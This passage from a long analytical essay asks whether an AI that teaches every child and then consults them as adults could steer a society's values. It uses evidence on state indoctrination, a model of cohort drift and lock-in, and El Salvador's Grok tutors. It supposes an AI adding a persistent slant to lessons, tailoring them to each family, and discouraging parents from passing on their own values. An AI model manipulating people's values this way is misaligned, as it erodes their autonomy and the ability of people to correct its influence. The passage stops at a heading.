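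In Aristotle's best city, citizens take turns at ruling and being ruled (1332b), a safeguard that Plato's city lacks. Someone who resented her lessons can later help decide what children learn. Elected governments offer a version of this, however much their schools shape what pupils believe. Under a sovereign AI, Hanna could answer consultations all her life but would never get a turn at choosing the lessons.

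### Where the comparison breaks

The rulers of the *Republic* take their aims from the good, which does not depend on the citizens' opinions. If they taught badly, the citizens would hold false beliefs, but the good would be unchanged, and a later philosopher could in principle notice how far the city had strayed from it. An AI that serves the considered judgements of the living population has no such independent standard. If it teaches badly, its pupils' judgements change and its aims change with them, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

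In exchange, people under such an AI have a power that Plato's farmers never get, because the AI has to change course when they change their minds. Coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI aims at what people would want if they knew more, falls somewhere in between. That AI could decide, as Plato's philosophers do, that everyone now alive is wrong, and Popper's question of how anyone could check would then apply to it.

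Plato's rulers are also products of the city, and each generation of them educates others like themselves to take over (540b). Unlike the teachers C. S. Lewis later worried about, who stand outside the values they pass on, these rulers hold those values themselves and may even believe the myth. Earlier rulers chose them for holding on to their convictions, so they would sincerely pass down any error the founders made. Only the founders could compare the city with anything else, since philosophers elsewhere grow up without their cities' help (520b).

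An AI teacher's first ideas come from human writing and from its designers, so they are rather like the founders' ideas. After some decades, though, it would be learning from adults it had taught. The groups that Qiu and colleagues modelled became too confident in this way, because each side mistook its own earlier opinions for new evidence.

Plato did not expect his city to last forever. In his account, the rulers will one day mistime the marriages, the children of those marriages will neglect their education, and the city will decline (546a–547a). Human rulers die, and their replacements never turn out exactly like them. An AI could teach for centuries without a successor, so it might never fail in this way.

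## How far have state schools shaped what their pupils believe as adults?

From the eighteenth century onwards, governments built schools that eventually reached almost every child, and some rulers said openly that they wanted those schools to teach obedience. Researchers have since tried to measure how much of such teaching lasts. They have surveyed former pupils in China a few years after school and in Germany half a century after the fall of the Nazis, and they have studied the later lives of American children whose states banned German from the classroom.

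### Why governments paid for schools

In Europe and Latin America, most children were already in primary school before their countries became democracies. In *Education or Indoctrination?*, the political scientist Agustina Paglayan (2022) argues that many rulers who didn't need the votes of the poor paid to educate poor children because rebellion had frightened them. In her account, force and concessions could end a revolt, but schooling might prevent the next one, because children are easier to shape than adults. She credits Plato, among other philosophers, with that idea.

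Prussia was an early example. In 1763 Frederick II made primary school compulsory in the countryside, having approved similar plans in 1754 after a run of peasant rebellions. Prussia was still preindustrial then, whereas England, which led the Industrial Revolution, was slow to school its children. Frederick wanted village children to learn religion and morals, but not so much that they left to become clerks in the cities. Johann Felbiger, who designed some of the reforms, argued that force would not make pupils reliably obedient. He thought that if schoolmasters convinced them that obeying was useful and right, they would obey as adults when nobody was forcing them.

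Paglayan collected enrolment figures for 40 countries between 1828 and 2015, and compared countries that had a civil war with countries that had not yet had one. In the twelve countries where war broke out under an undemocratic government, about 20% of children aged five to fourteen were in primary school before the war. Within twenty years of the war, enrolment had risen 11.2 percentage points more than expected from the comparison countries. Banking crises had no such effect, so rulers were probably reacting to disorder rather than to crises in general.

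She examined the motive more closely in Chile. In 1859, radical liberals in the northern mining province of Atacama raised a force that at first outnumbered the government's by four to one. A month after defeating them, President Manuel Montt told Congress that its most urgent task was to create a school system that would correct the bad habits of the masses. He had barely mentioned primary schools in his speeches of the two previous years. Bills for a national school system had failed in 1843 and 1849, but Congress passed one in 1860, and the government then concentrated its new schools in Atacama. The new curriculum included Catholic doctrine, so the schools weren't a concession to the rebels, who had wanted the Church out of state affairs. Training miners wasn't the main purpose either, because the government built far fewer schools in Coquimbo, the mining province next door, where it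 had put down the revolt easily.

Paglayan cautions that countries that fought civil wars may have differed from the others in ways she could not measure, and that enrolment depends on parents as well as governments. Her argument is about what rulers wanted, and she leaves open whether their schools made anyone more obedient.

Agustina Paglayan extended the argument in her book *Raised to Obey* (2024), and reviewers disputed parts of it. Jonathan Zimmerman, a historian of education at the University of Pennsylvania, admires the research but complains that she never makes clear who counts as an elite or how anyone can know elites' motives (*The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, Education Next, 2025). He argues that the United States fits her theory badly because almost all white men there could vote before the movement for public schools took off in the 1830s. He adds that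 she quotes Thomas Jefferson on schools as guarantors of order but leaves out his claim that schooling would teach citizens to watch their leaders. Many poor families, he says, also wanted schools because they expected their children to gain from them.

Matus (2025), in *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?*, thinks the book treats teachers as mere functionaries. In Romania, teachers resisted the reforms of Spiru Haret, and in the Austro-Hungarian Empire, Czech-language schools ran alongside the official system and helped revive Czech culture. A government that wants obedience relies on teachers, parents and pupils to carry out its orders, and they have plans of their own. To measure how much schooling changes pupils' beliefs, researchers have to compare people who were much alike except in what their schools taught them.

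### A new politics textbook in China

Such comparisons are rare, because governments usually rewrite schoolbooks when much else is changing too. A reform in China allowed an unusually clean one. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced new politics textbooks for the last three years of secondary school, a few provinces at a time. Students who began those three years in the year of the switch used entirely different books from those who had begun a year earlier, and prepared for a different version of the university entrance exam. The government's published aims were for students to trust that officials followed the law, value China's own political and economic institutions, see the country's ethnic groups as one nation and care about the environment.

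*Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a 2013 survey of nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. It takes the difference in views between neighbouring year groups in provinces that switched curriculum, and subtracts the difference between the same year groups in provinces that did not. This removes lasting differences between provinces and any change that affected a whole year group across the country.

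Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and rated China as more democratic. They were warier of unrestrained democracy and free markets, and less likely to have bought stocks or bonds. On these political and economic questions, views moved by about 10–20% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely students differ. If their views follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would take a student from the middle of a group of 100 to between 54th and 58th place. Some answers moved further, with the share of students who gave local government four out of five for trust rising by nearly 12 percentage points, an increase of more than half.

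Cantoni and colleagues also estimated a persuasion rate, meaning the percentage of students who adopted the government's view because of the new books, out of those who would not otherwise have held it. The median across all questions was 8%. If 50 students in every 100 would have agreed with the government anyway, an 8% rate means the books persuaded 4 of the other 50. The rate was above 20% for more than a quarter of the questions. Other researchers had estimated a rate of 3–8% for the American television channel Fox News.

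Some students might have repeated what examiners once wanted to hear. To avoid this, Cantoni and colleagues took most of their questions from ordinary social surveys, and 65% of students still gave local government three or less out of five. Students' trust in banks, charities and foreign investors didn't change, so the new books had not just made them more agreeable. Politeness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though some students may have been cautious even in a private online survey, because criticism can be risky in their country.

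The government failed in other aims. Students did not become significantly more likely to see the ethnic groups as one nation, and their support for protecting the environment, if anything, fell. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen a conflict between the environment and economic growth, which the government also wanted, and that the books gave the environment less emphasis. Political activity such as voting hardly changed, but undergraduates in Beijing had few chances to vote.

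Only 18.6% of undergraduates answered the survey. The researchers later recruited 347 students who had ignored the original invitation. Their results showed effects in the same direction for eight of twelve groups of questions, but differed considerably for political behaviour and for faith in ordinary people's judgement. The students had left school no more than four years earlier and still lived under the government that had commissioned the books. Peking University takes students who learn textbooks exceptionally well, which may inflate the effect, but it also has a reputation for liberal views, which may reduce it. Above all, both sets of books came from the same government, so the study measures only the effect of replacing an old version of one subject with a new one. The effect of Chinese schooling as a whole could be much larger.

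### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

The Nazi regime lasted twelve years, and its schoolchildren then lived for decades in a country that officially condemned its beliefs. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, asked whether those beliefs had survived. They used answers about attitudes to Jews from the 1996 and 2006 rounds of the German Social Survey, a large national poll. One question was whether Jews exploited their status as victims for money. According to Sokol (2015) in *The Jerusalem Post*, 17% of those questioned blamed Jews for their own fate and 21% wanted to deny them equal rights.

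Voigtländer and Voth found that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than Germans born earlier or later. Age alone does not explain this, because the oldest respondents would then have been the most prejudiced. Average views were much more negative among people born in the 1920s and 1930s, so the difference did not come only from a few extremists. The surveys took place 51 and 61 years after the regime fell, so whatever these people had absorbed as children had outlasted most of their working lives.

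The effect was strongest among people from districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914, when no one in the survey had yet started school. An earlier version of the research, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012), found that a district's support for such parties between 1890 and 1933 still predicted attitudes there, and that parents had passed their attitudes on to their children. Voth told *The Jerusalem Post* that indoctrination can last surprisingly long but has to be compatible with something people already believe.

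Voigtländer and Voth think schooling probably had more effect than radio or cinema propaganda. Their study can't isolate the effect of schooling as clearly as the Chinese study can, because the Nazis changed nearly everything in a child's life at once. Children also joined Nazi youth organisations, heard the same message at public events and lived through a war, and there is no comparison group of German children the same age who escaped all of this. The results are strong evidence that a regime can shape a generation's beliefs for life, but weaker evidence of how much its lessons alone contributed.

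### East Germans after reunification

Germany also provided a test of what happens when the teaching stops. From 1945 to 1990, people who had been citizens of one country lived under communism in the East and capitalism in the West. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) compared the two populations after reunification and found that East Germans favoured state intervention more. Differences in economic interests did not explain the gap. In a 2005 version of the paper, they calculated that full agreement would take one to two generations.

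That now looks too optimistic. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) extends the comparison to 27 years after reunification. East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans, and the gap was narrowing more and more slowly. People born after 1990, who never attended a communist school, also showed signs of the gap, apparently because their parents had passed their views on.

Communist schooling does not explain the original difference well, because the effect was strongest among older people. An East German who was sixty at reunification had been fifteen when the war ended, so she had done most of her schooling under the Nazis and spent her adult life under communism. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* reports two possible causes that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln offer. Schools may have taught the virtues of communism, or people may have got used to a state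 that did a great deal for them. The second cause would affect adults as well as children, and the age pattern suggests that it mattered.

Of these cases, East Germany comes closest to an authority consulting people it has shaped. After 1990, East Germans whose views communism had helped to shape voted on how much the reunited country should tax and spend. But the government consulting them was new and had no plan to make them want more redistribution.

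### Bans on German in American schools

During and after the First World War, many Americans saw German speakers as a threat, and several states banned German from their schools. In 1919 alone, sixteen states made English the only language of instruction. Supporters hoped such laws would make the children of immigrants more American.

In *Backlash* (2020), the political scientist Vasiliki Fouka looked at what those children did as adults, and her results point the other way. As she had already reported in a 2016 version, people who had been subject to the bans in elementary school were less likely to volunteer for the army in the Second World War, and more likely to marry other German Americans and give their own children unmistakably German names. These are actions rather than survey answers, so they are hard to dismiss as politeness, but they are only indirect evidence of loyalty, since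 someone might have stayed out of the army for many reasons.

Fouka (2023) attributes the result to parents who resented the ban and put more effort into passing on their culture at home. Their example encouraged their neighbours. As evidence, she compares Sunday-school numbers and the share of church services held in German in places with and without a ban. Families and churches had the motive and the means to replace the teaching that the law removed from schools.

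Not every such law provoked a reaction. The economists Lleras-Muney and Shertzer studied how English-only laws affected immigrant children in general, and SIOE, an association of economists who study institutions, describes the effect they found as close to nil. On average, the laws made children no more or less likely to speak English, read, stay in school or serve in the army. Literacy in English did rise among children in city centres and those whose parents were illiterate or not fluent. Most immigrant children were already becoming American quickly without the laws. Both findings can be true, since an average over all immigrants can hide a reaction among Germans, who had the most reason to feel attacked.

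Elsewhere, schools did bring people closer to the identity that governments wanted. Fouka lists nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia as successes. Cantoni and colleagues point out that the Catalan evidence is harder to interpret than the Chinese evidence, because the language of instruction and the content changed together during wide political change.

### What decided whether it worked

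Agreement between home and school mattered a great deal in Germany and the United States. Nazi teaching worked best where families had been voting for antisemites for decades, and the American bans failed with families who wanted their children to speak German. In China, though, students whose parents belonged to the Communist Party held different views from other students, but the new textbooks moved both groups by similar amounts. Perhaps home matters most when a lesson concerns something a family already cares about, such as its language or a group it hates. Few Chinese parents may have had strong opinions on how a textbook described the powers of a village head.

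State schooling shaped pupils' beliefs even when they had access to other information. The Chinese students could use the internet, and the new textbooks affected those who followed foreign media about as much as the rest. The effects of Nazi schooling persisted in Germans who had the rest of their lives to hear the case against antisemitism. The independent sources that defeated a school policy were parents and churches, which taught children regularly and cared whether they learned.

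The evidence on whether younger people are more easily influenced is mixed. Children's beliefs changed more than their elders' did under the Nazis, but the oldest East Germans, who had lived under communism the longest, changed most. Length of exposure may matter as much as youth. In China, three years of one subject measurably changed the opinions of students who were already about fifteen when they began.

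Recognizing a state's political aims did not, by itself, give people much protection from its influence. Chinese students knew that the Party had a political interest in their textbooks, but the books still changed their views. German-speaking families in the United States also knew what their states were trying to do, and they resisted. One difference, which may help explain their resistance, is that the American laws took away something the families valued, while the Chinese books gave a slanted account of institutions that most students had little experience of.

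### What an AI tutor could change

A national textbook gives every child the same lesson, a uniformity that John Stuart Mill disliked in state education, so it will clash with what some families believe. An AI tutor could vary the lesson. If a ministry wanted Hanna's class to favour residences for the old, the tutor could tell a religious family's child that good residences honour the old, and tell the child of two overworked nurses that residences save families from exhaustion. This would make it easier to meet Voth's condition that teaching has to fit what people already believe. Families would also have less to unite against, since they would not all have seen the same lesson.

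An AI tutor could also remove one obstacle between what a ministry decides and what pupils are taught. Paglayan notes that governments often fail to make teachers carry out their policies accurately. A teacher may skip a chapter she finds absurd, or read it aloud in a tone that shows the class what she thinks of it. Copies of one AI would be more likely to follow an instruction the same way everywhere, which would help if the instruction is to teach every child to read but do harm if it is a mistake.

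Hanna's 2,280 hours with the AI start at six and could cover every subject, whereas the Chinese reform changed a few books for teenagers. That is a reason to expect larger effects, but no one can work out how much larger by multiplying the Chinese result by the extra hours. The median persuasion rate of 8% comes from one change of textbook at one university, and each extra hour of teaching may do far less than the first. The German results carry over even less well, because those children grew up amid a dictatorship and a war, which no plausible AI tutor would reproduce. These results show how long childhood beliefs can last, but not how easily a tutor could instil them.

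Researchers could study the Chinese reform because the government had published its aims and textbooks. Cantoni and colleagues found that the word "election" appeared 2 times in the old editions and 120 times in the new. An AI that talks to each child separately leaves no editions to compare, and outsiders could search its millions of conversations only if someone kept them and gave outsiders access. If the AI's slant also drifted a little each year in every school at once, neighbouring year groups would have almost the same lessons. Comparing year groups, which revealed the effect in China, would then show hardly any difference, however far the beliefs of both groups had shifted.

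After reunification, East Germans' views moved towards those of West Germans, who had grown up under a different system. Pupils all taught by a single AI might have no differently taught population to learn from, and researchers might have none to compare them with.

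## How quickly would AI-taught generations change the population being consulted?

If a single AI began teaching all of a country's children, people who had left school before it arrived would remain the majority of adults for several decades, so they would dominate the early consultations. As they died and younger people replaced them, average opinion could move a long way even if no one changed their mind. Sociologists call this cohort replacement.

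### How long it takes to replace the people consulted

Suppose that adults are aged 18 to 78 and that each year's cohort is the same size, so the adult population consists of sixty cohorts. The AI starts by teaching six-year-olds, so for twelve years nobody it has taught from the beginning is old enough to be consulted. After that, one fully AI-taught cohort reaches adulthood each year and one untaught cohort dies. After t years, the AI-taught share of adults is (t − 12)/60, which is 30% after 30 years, 50% after 42 and 100% after 72.

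The AI's teaching could decide a vote well before it has reached half the voters. Suppose 45% of adults who grew up without the AI prefer residences for the old, compared with 60% of those it taught. Residences win a majority once AI-taught people make up a third of adults, which happens 32 years after the AI starts teaching, when Hanna is 38.

If the AI took over every classroom on the same day, older children would get part of their schooling from it, and after twelve years a fifth of adults would have had at least some AI schooling. The share would grow faster than this in a country with many children and more slowly in one that took in many adult immigrants.

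More importantly, the arithmetic assumes that Hanna at fifty thinks roughly what she thought at eighteen.

### Do people keep the values they had at eighteen?

Krosnick and Alwin's *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989) compared two hypotheses about how openness to attitude change varies with age, using American election studies that interviewed the same people more than once between 1956 and 1980. Under the impressionable years hypothesis, people are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then their openness drops sharply and stays low. Under the increasing persistence hypothesis, people gradually become harder to change throughout life. *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026), a blog post from Understanding Society, judges that Krosnick and Alwin found reasonable support for the impressionable years hypothesis and puts those years at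 ages 18 to 25.

*Opening "Openness to Change"* tests whether young adults change more than older adults only because more happens to them. It uses Watergate, the scandal that brought down President Nixon, because Americans of all ages lived through it at once, and finds that the young still reacted more.

School ends at eighteen, just as the impressionable years begin, so Hanna's first job and her friends at university may undo much of what she learned from an AI teacher. But she will probably keep the views she holds at 25 for the next fifty years.

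Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked for lasting change in adults' answers to 183 questions that the General Social Survey, a large American poll, asked the same people three times. If people change their minds for good, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If their answers only vary around a fixed view, the first and second should predict the third equally well. On whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If none of them had changed their minds for good, about 129 would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. About 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, therefore seem to have changed for good.

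Kiley and Vaisey found even weaker signs of lasting change on at least three-quarters of the questions, and no sign on 40%. On most questions, under 1% of people changed their views lastingly, and on no question did more than 5%. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used a second method and found stronger evidence that views stay fixed. They split the answers into 536 sets, of which 71% fitted fixed views better, 16% fitted lasting change better, and the rest were inconclusive. They concluded that most of these views had settled before adulthood, which would make school matter more than the impressionable years hypothesis implies.

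These studies followed each person for only about four years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points out that longer studies do find changes after major life events, and it proposes a model with both an early imprint and a continuing chance of change. Kiley and Vaisey's method also can't detect a shift that moves everyone the same way, which an AI talking with every adult might produce.

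Public opinion has sometimes changed faster than cohort replacement can easily explain. Kiley and Vaisey mention that in 1972 over 40% of American adults supported laws against interracial marriage, and that thirty years later so few did that the survey dropped the question. In the simplified population above, thirty years replaces half of all adults. If support had been equal at every age and no one had changed their mind, about 20% would still have supported the laws. So either most supporters were already old in 1972, or many people changed their minds.

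Kiley and Vaisey found that people under thirty changed their views more on most questions with a clear age difference. One exception was whether ageing parents should live with their children, where older people changed more. They suggest that people may not have to think about some questions until later in life. Hanna's vote at eighteen for residences may therefore be one of her less settled opinions, and she could well revise it when her own parents need care.

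### A slant that never stops adding up

A small model makes the loop's long-run effect easier to see. Its numbers are invented to illustrate the effect, not to forecast it, and the model assumes that people keep the values they have at eighteen.

Suppose a question has a numerical answer, such as how much care families should personally give their elderly relatives. Let M be the average answer among current adults, measured in standard deviations of today's opinions. The AI teaches M + b, where b is a small, constant slant. The AI accounts for a share w of the influence on each child's values, and everything else in the child's life accounts for the remaining 1 − w.

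Suppose that everything else also follows the adult average, as parents, neighbours and new books roughly do. A cohort then turns eighteen with an average of

w(M + b) + (1 − w)M = M + wb.

Every new cohort is therefore wb ahead of the adults it joins. Adults range from 18 to 78, so the average adult turned eighteen thirty years ago. If opinion moves steadily by r a year, the newest cohort is ahead of the average by thirty years' movement, or 30r. Since that gap is also wb,

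r = wb/30.

In this formula the drift doesn't slow down, because the AI adds its slant to an average that already contains the slant it gave earlier cohorts. With w = 0.5 and b = 0.2, opinion drifts by 0.1/30, or about 0.0033, standard deviations a year, which is 0.33 a century. If answers follow a bell curve, a century of drift turns an even split into roughly 63 to 37.

In this example, each cohort is 0.1 standard deviations ahead of the adults it joins. That is at the low end of the range of effects that China's new textbooks had on students' political views, so the assumed effect isn't unreasonably large, though the values of w and b are guesses.

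The drift starts at half its long-run rate, because the first people to die are no further from the average than anyone else, and it takes about a lifetime to reach full speed. It totals about 0.30 over the first hundred years after the AI's earliest pupils turn eighteen. Children also learn the views adults held some years before the children grow up. If that delay averages six years, the 30 in the formula becomes 36 and the drift is a sixth slower.

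Such a drift would be hard to detect. If a pollster surveyed 1,000 random adults now and another 1,000 later, chance alone could make the two averages differ by 0.09 standard deviations, which is as much as this drift produces in 27 years.

### What an independent source changes

Now suppose that the rest of the child's upbringing comes from an independent source with a fixed value, A, such as a religious tradition or old books that children actually read. A cohort then turns eighteen with an average of w(M + b) + (1 − w)A.

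Opinion stops moving when new cohorts agree with the adults they join, which means that

M = w(M + b) + (1 − w)A.

Taking wM from both sides gives (1 − w)M = wb + (1 − w)A, and dividing by 1 − w gives

M = A + wb/(1 − w).

The total shift away from A is therefore wb/(1 − w), however long the AI teaches. With w = 0.5 and b = 0.2 it is 0.2. With w = 0.9 it is 1.8, which turns an even split into 96 to 4. The slant is the same in both cases, but with w = 0.9 only a tenth of each child's upbringing pulls back towards A.

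The table keeps b at 0.2 and counts the hundred years from the day the first pupils turn eighteen.

| Teaching share (w) | Shift after 100 years, no independent source | Shift after 100 years, source fixed at A | Final shift, source fixed at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 1.80 |

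At a low teaching share, the independent source stops the drift while it is still barely noticeable. At a share of 0.9, the source makes little difference in the first century (0.48 against 0.54), and opinion takes about 210 years to move halfway to its limit. People living through that first century could not easily tell from the size of the change whether it would ever stop.

Parents are an independent source only for a while. Hanna's mother grew up without the AI and can tell her daughter what the stories leave out, but Hanna will teach her own children what she learned in twelve years of the AI's lessons. A country that relies on parents to hold opinion near A will therefore move, over about two generations, towards the situation in which the rest of upbringing follows M. Old books and deliberately preserved traditions would last longer, though the grown pupils would decide whether to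 keep them up.

### One teacher for everybody

A single teacher would also reduce how much people differ from one another. Suppose each child's view is w times the AI's view, T, plus 1 − w times their parents' view, P. The AI's part is the same for every child, so the differences between children are only 1 − w times as large as those between their parents. With w = 0.5, the spread of values halves in one generation and falls to a quarter in two.

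As a result, a minority can shrink a lot even if the slant is zero. Suppose 30% of people hold a view because they are far enough to one side of the average on some scale. If the spread halves, only about 15% are still that far out, and if it halves again, about 2% are.

Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, note that a population becomes uniform in the long run if each child's trait is a weighted average of the parent's trait and society's mean. But friendships, temperament and luck also give each generation differences that its parents did not have. If these new differences stay the same size from one generation to the next, the spread with w = 0.5 stops shrinking at about 1.15 times that size. The halving therefore applies to the differences that families pass on, but perhaps not to all differences.

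### Why minorities survive when parents try harder

The mixing model treats parents as passive, but many would work harder to pass on their values if they saw a school pulling their children away from them. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models the effects of this response.

Their model has two possible traits, and each parent has one child. The parent passes on their own trait with probability d. Otherwise, the child copies an adult chosen at random from the whole population. Parents want children who share their values, but persuading a child takes effort, so they choose how hard to try. Parents in a large majority can try less, because a child who copies a random adult will probably pick up their trait anyway. Parents in a small minority need to try harder, because that child would probably pick up the other trait.

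In a simple version of the model, d equals (1 − q)V, where q is the share of adults who have the parent's trait and V measures how much the parent would mind a child with the other one. Suppose that 20% of adults think old people should live with their families and have a V of 0.6, while the other 80% favour residences and have a V of 0.4. The family-care parents succeed directly with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the others with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. In the next generation, the share favouring family care rises from 20% to about 26%. It keeps rising until it reaches 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4), or 60%, where both groups of parents succeed equally often. Neither view disappears, whatever the starting shares.

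Minority cultures have been resilient, within limits. Bisin and Verdier write in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization* that pervasive evidence of resilient ethnic and religious traits motivated much of the research on cultural transmission. But *Culture and Institutions*, a page of research summaries, includes an estimate that 75% of immigrants in Italy integrate into the majority culture within a generation.

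An AI teacher weakens the mechanism that protects minorities in the model. Suppose a share s of the children whose parents fail to persuade them copy the AI, which favours residences, instead of a random adult. Suppose also that a tiny group of n families favours family care and directly persuades a fraction d of its own children. In the original model, children elsewhere copy each adult about once per generation, so the group would also gain about n recruits, but the AI cuts this to n(1 − s). The group's next generation therefore has about n(d + 1 − s) members, which is larger than n only if d is greater than s. Without the AI, s is zero, so any effort by the parents is enough for the group to grow. If the AI has 70% of the influence outside the home and the most devoted parents succeed 60% of the time, the group shrinks.

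In another case Bisin and Verdier describe, "It takes a village to raise a child", parents can persuade a child directly only if a randomly chosen role model shares their trait. Parents in a small minority rarely get that support, so they put in less effort, and a trait that starts below a certain share of the population dies out. If the AI were every child's role model, parents who agreed with it would always have its support, and parents who disagreed would never persuade their children directly.

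Their analysis also provides an argument for having parents do less. When parents on opposite sides both work to pass on their values, some of their effort cancels out. Bisin and Verdier prove that both sides could cut back by the right amounts without changing the path the population follows. An AI that counted parents' effort as a burden could take this as a reason to discourage them from teaching their own values. But the proof assumes that the majority's parents also cut back by the right amount, and a minority that had given up its own efforts would depend on the AI to make sure they did.

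### Longer lives

Cohorts are replaced as people die, so longer lives would slow the change. If people lived to 138 instead of 78, there would be 120 adult cohorts. AI-taught people would make up half of all adults after 72 years instead of 42, and all adults after 132. On average, adults would have turned 18 sixty years earlier, so without an independent source the drift would halve to wb/60 a year.

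If people stopped dying while the same number were born each year, the adult population would keep growing and each new cohort would be a smaller fraction of it. AI-taught people would make up half of adults after 84 years, but 90% only after 660 years. With w = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the drift would be about 0.09 instead of 0.30 in the hundred years after the first pupils turned eighteen, and about 0.05 in the next hundred.

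That looks like good protection against a biased teacher, but it protects the older generation's mistakes just as well. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes death as a natural limit on how long any set of values persists, and expects advanced AI to make much longer lives possible. It cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and newcomers with better ideas replace them, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. That would require the newcomers to grow up without anyone influencing their values too heavily. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) lists human immortality among the conditions that could together make the world's values settle by default, because it would reduce the drift in values between generations. Value lock-in, in which a society's guiding values become very unlikely to change again, could therefore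 happen because a teacher is too influential or because the people it consults are never replaced.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* also considers designing new people to have chosen preferences. In the model, this would be a teaching share of 1. Each new cohort would start with values of exactly M + b, independent sources would have no effect, and the spread of values would vanish in one generation.

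### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that adults never change, but a superintelligence that consults them would presumably talk to them as well. If it moved every adult by one-hundredth of its slant each year, that would add 0.2 standard deviations a century to the 0.33 from teaching. The General Social Survey suggests that such lasting changes are rare, but none of the adults it surveyed had talked to a superintelligence. Life experience could also move adults away from the slant, as it might when Hanna's parents grow old.

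The model also leaves out backlash. Parents who notice the slant may teach the opposite, as German-speaking families in the United States did when their states banned German from the classroom. Suppose that parents who would have taught A teach A − g instead. The final shift becomes wb/(1 − w) − g, which is zero when g = wb/(1 − w). If the AI accounts for half of a child's upbringing, parents can cancel the shift by leaning 0.2 standard deviations the other way, which is probably manageable. If it accounts for nine-tenths, they would have to teach a view 1.8 standard deviations from their own, which few would want to do even if they could.

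Bisin and Verdier's 2023 review describes a model by Michaeli and Wu in which parents exaggerate their views to offset the influence of their children's friends. Under some conditions, this makes each generation more polarised than the last. In a similar model by Spiro, parents also exaggerate, but the population still converges, though more slowly.

The slant may also change over a century. If a new version of the AI arrived every ten years, each equally likely to lean 0.2 in either direction, many of the errors would cancel, and the typical shift after a century would be about 0.1 instead of 0.33. In the long run, the drift becomes large only if the slant keeps the same direction, so a small bias that every version inherits could matter more than a large one that the next version corrects.

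Finally, the AI might not teach every child the same thing. If parents' requests pulled it in different directions, the slants could average out to zero and opinion would not drift. But it could also start from each family's views and add the same small slant to all of them. A child whose parents were at P would then grow up at P + wb. The differences between families would stay as large as before, but the average would still drift by wb/30 a year. Even if people in Hanna's country argued about residences as fiercely as ever, that would not prove the AI had not influenced them.

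## What do AI tutors teach today, and do they change what people value?

The numbers for w and b in the model are guesses, because nobody knows how much of a child's value formation an AI tutor accounts for or which way the tutor leans. But well over a thousand schools now use AI tutors, and governments and companies have had to decide who picks the tutor and who controls what it tells children about questions that divide adults. Researchers have also tested how far a chatbot can move people's opinions. None of this evidence is about a superintelligence. The national programmes are only a few years old, so no country has yet consulted a generation of adults who had an AI tutor throughout school.

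### El Salvador chooses Grok

xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, announced in December of that year that its chatbot Grok would tutor over a million pupils in more than 5,000 Salvadoran public schools within two years. The government had begun in 2024 with ten schools and has since reached about a thousand, according to Canal 12's *Banco Mundial destaca la inteligencia artificial en la educación*. President Nayib Bukele wants the tutors in every public school within 18 months, San Marino RTV reports. Grok is one of several tools, and El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) names Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs as the other developers.

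The government chose the model, and Exame's *Bukele troca Bitcoin por IA e cria política extrema* (2026) reports that the presidential palace controls the project directly. In the 171 pilot schools, Grok taught maths, science and reading at each child's pace while a teacher supervised. Those subjects leave less room for slant than history does, although the texts used in reading lessons could still be slanted.

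xAI, which develops Grok, and El Salvador's education ministry both influence what Grok tells a Salvadoran child about a contested question. Infobae's *Estudiantes del sector público salvadoreño tendrán tutor gratuito con IA* (2026) reports that Grok will adapt its teaching to the national curriculum, which the ministry sets. The ministry has strong views about some of that content. Human Rights Watch (2022) reported that the ministry fired the head of the national teacher-training institute after an educational television programme explained sexual orientation. The government has since banned inclusive language (wording that covers people of every gender) from state schools, according to The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025).

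xAI controls how Grok behaves wherever the curriculum is silent, and its record on the social network X is poor. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions. In July 2025 it posted praise of Hitler after another update. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children and technology, judged the version on X unsafe for children and teenagers, as Klein (2026), in *‘Grok’ Chatbot Is Bad for Kids, Review Finds*, reports. The school tutor may behave quite differently. But a company that can alter every copy of a chatbot overnight can do the same to every copy of a tutor, by accident or on purpose.

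The agreement provides for regular audits and governance rules, according to Infobae, and these could matter a great deal if outsiders get to see the results. The political mood doesn't favour strict audits or rules. Stacy Herbert, director of El Salvador's National Bitcoin Office, promotes the country as "the World's AI Sandbox" and contrasts it with countries that put up regulatory barriers, according to Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026).

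### China, Estonia and Israel divide the choice differently

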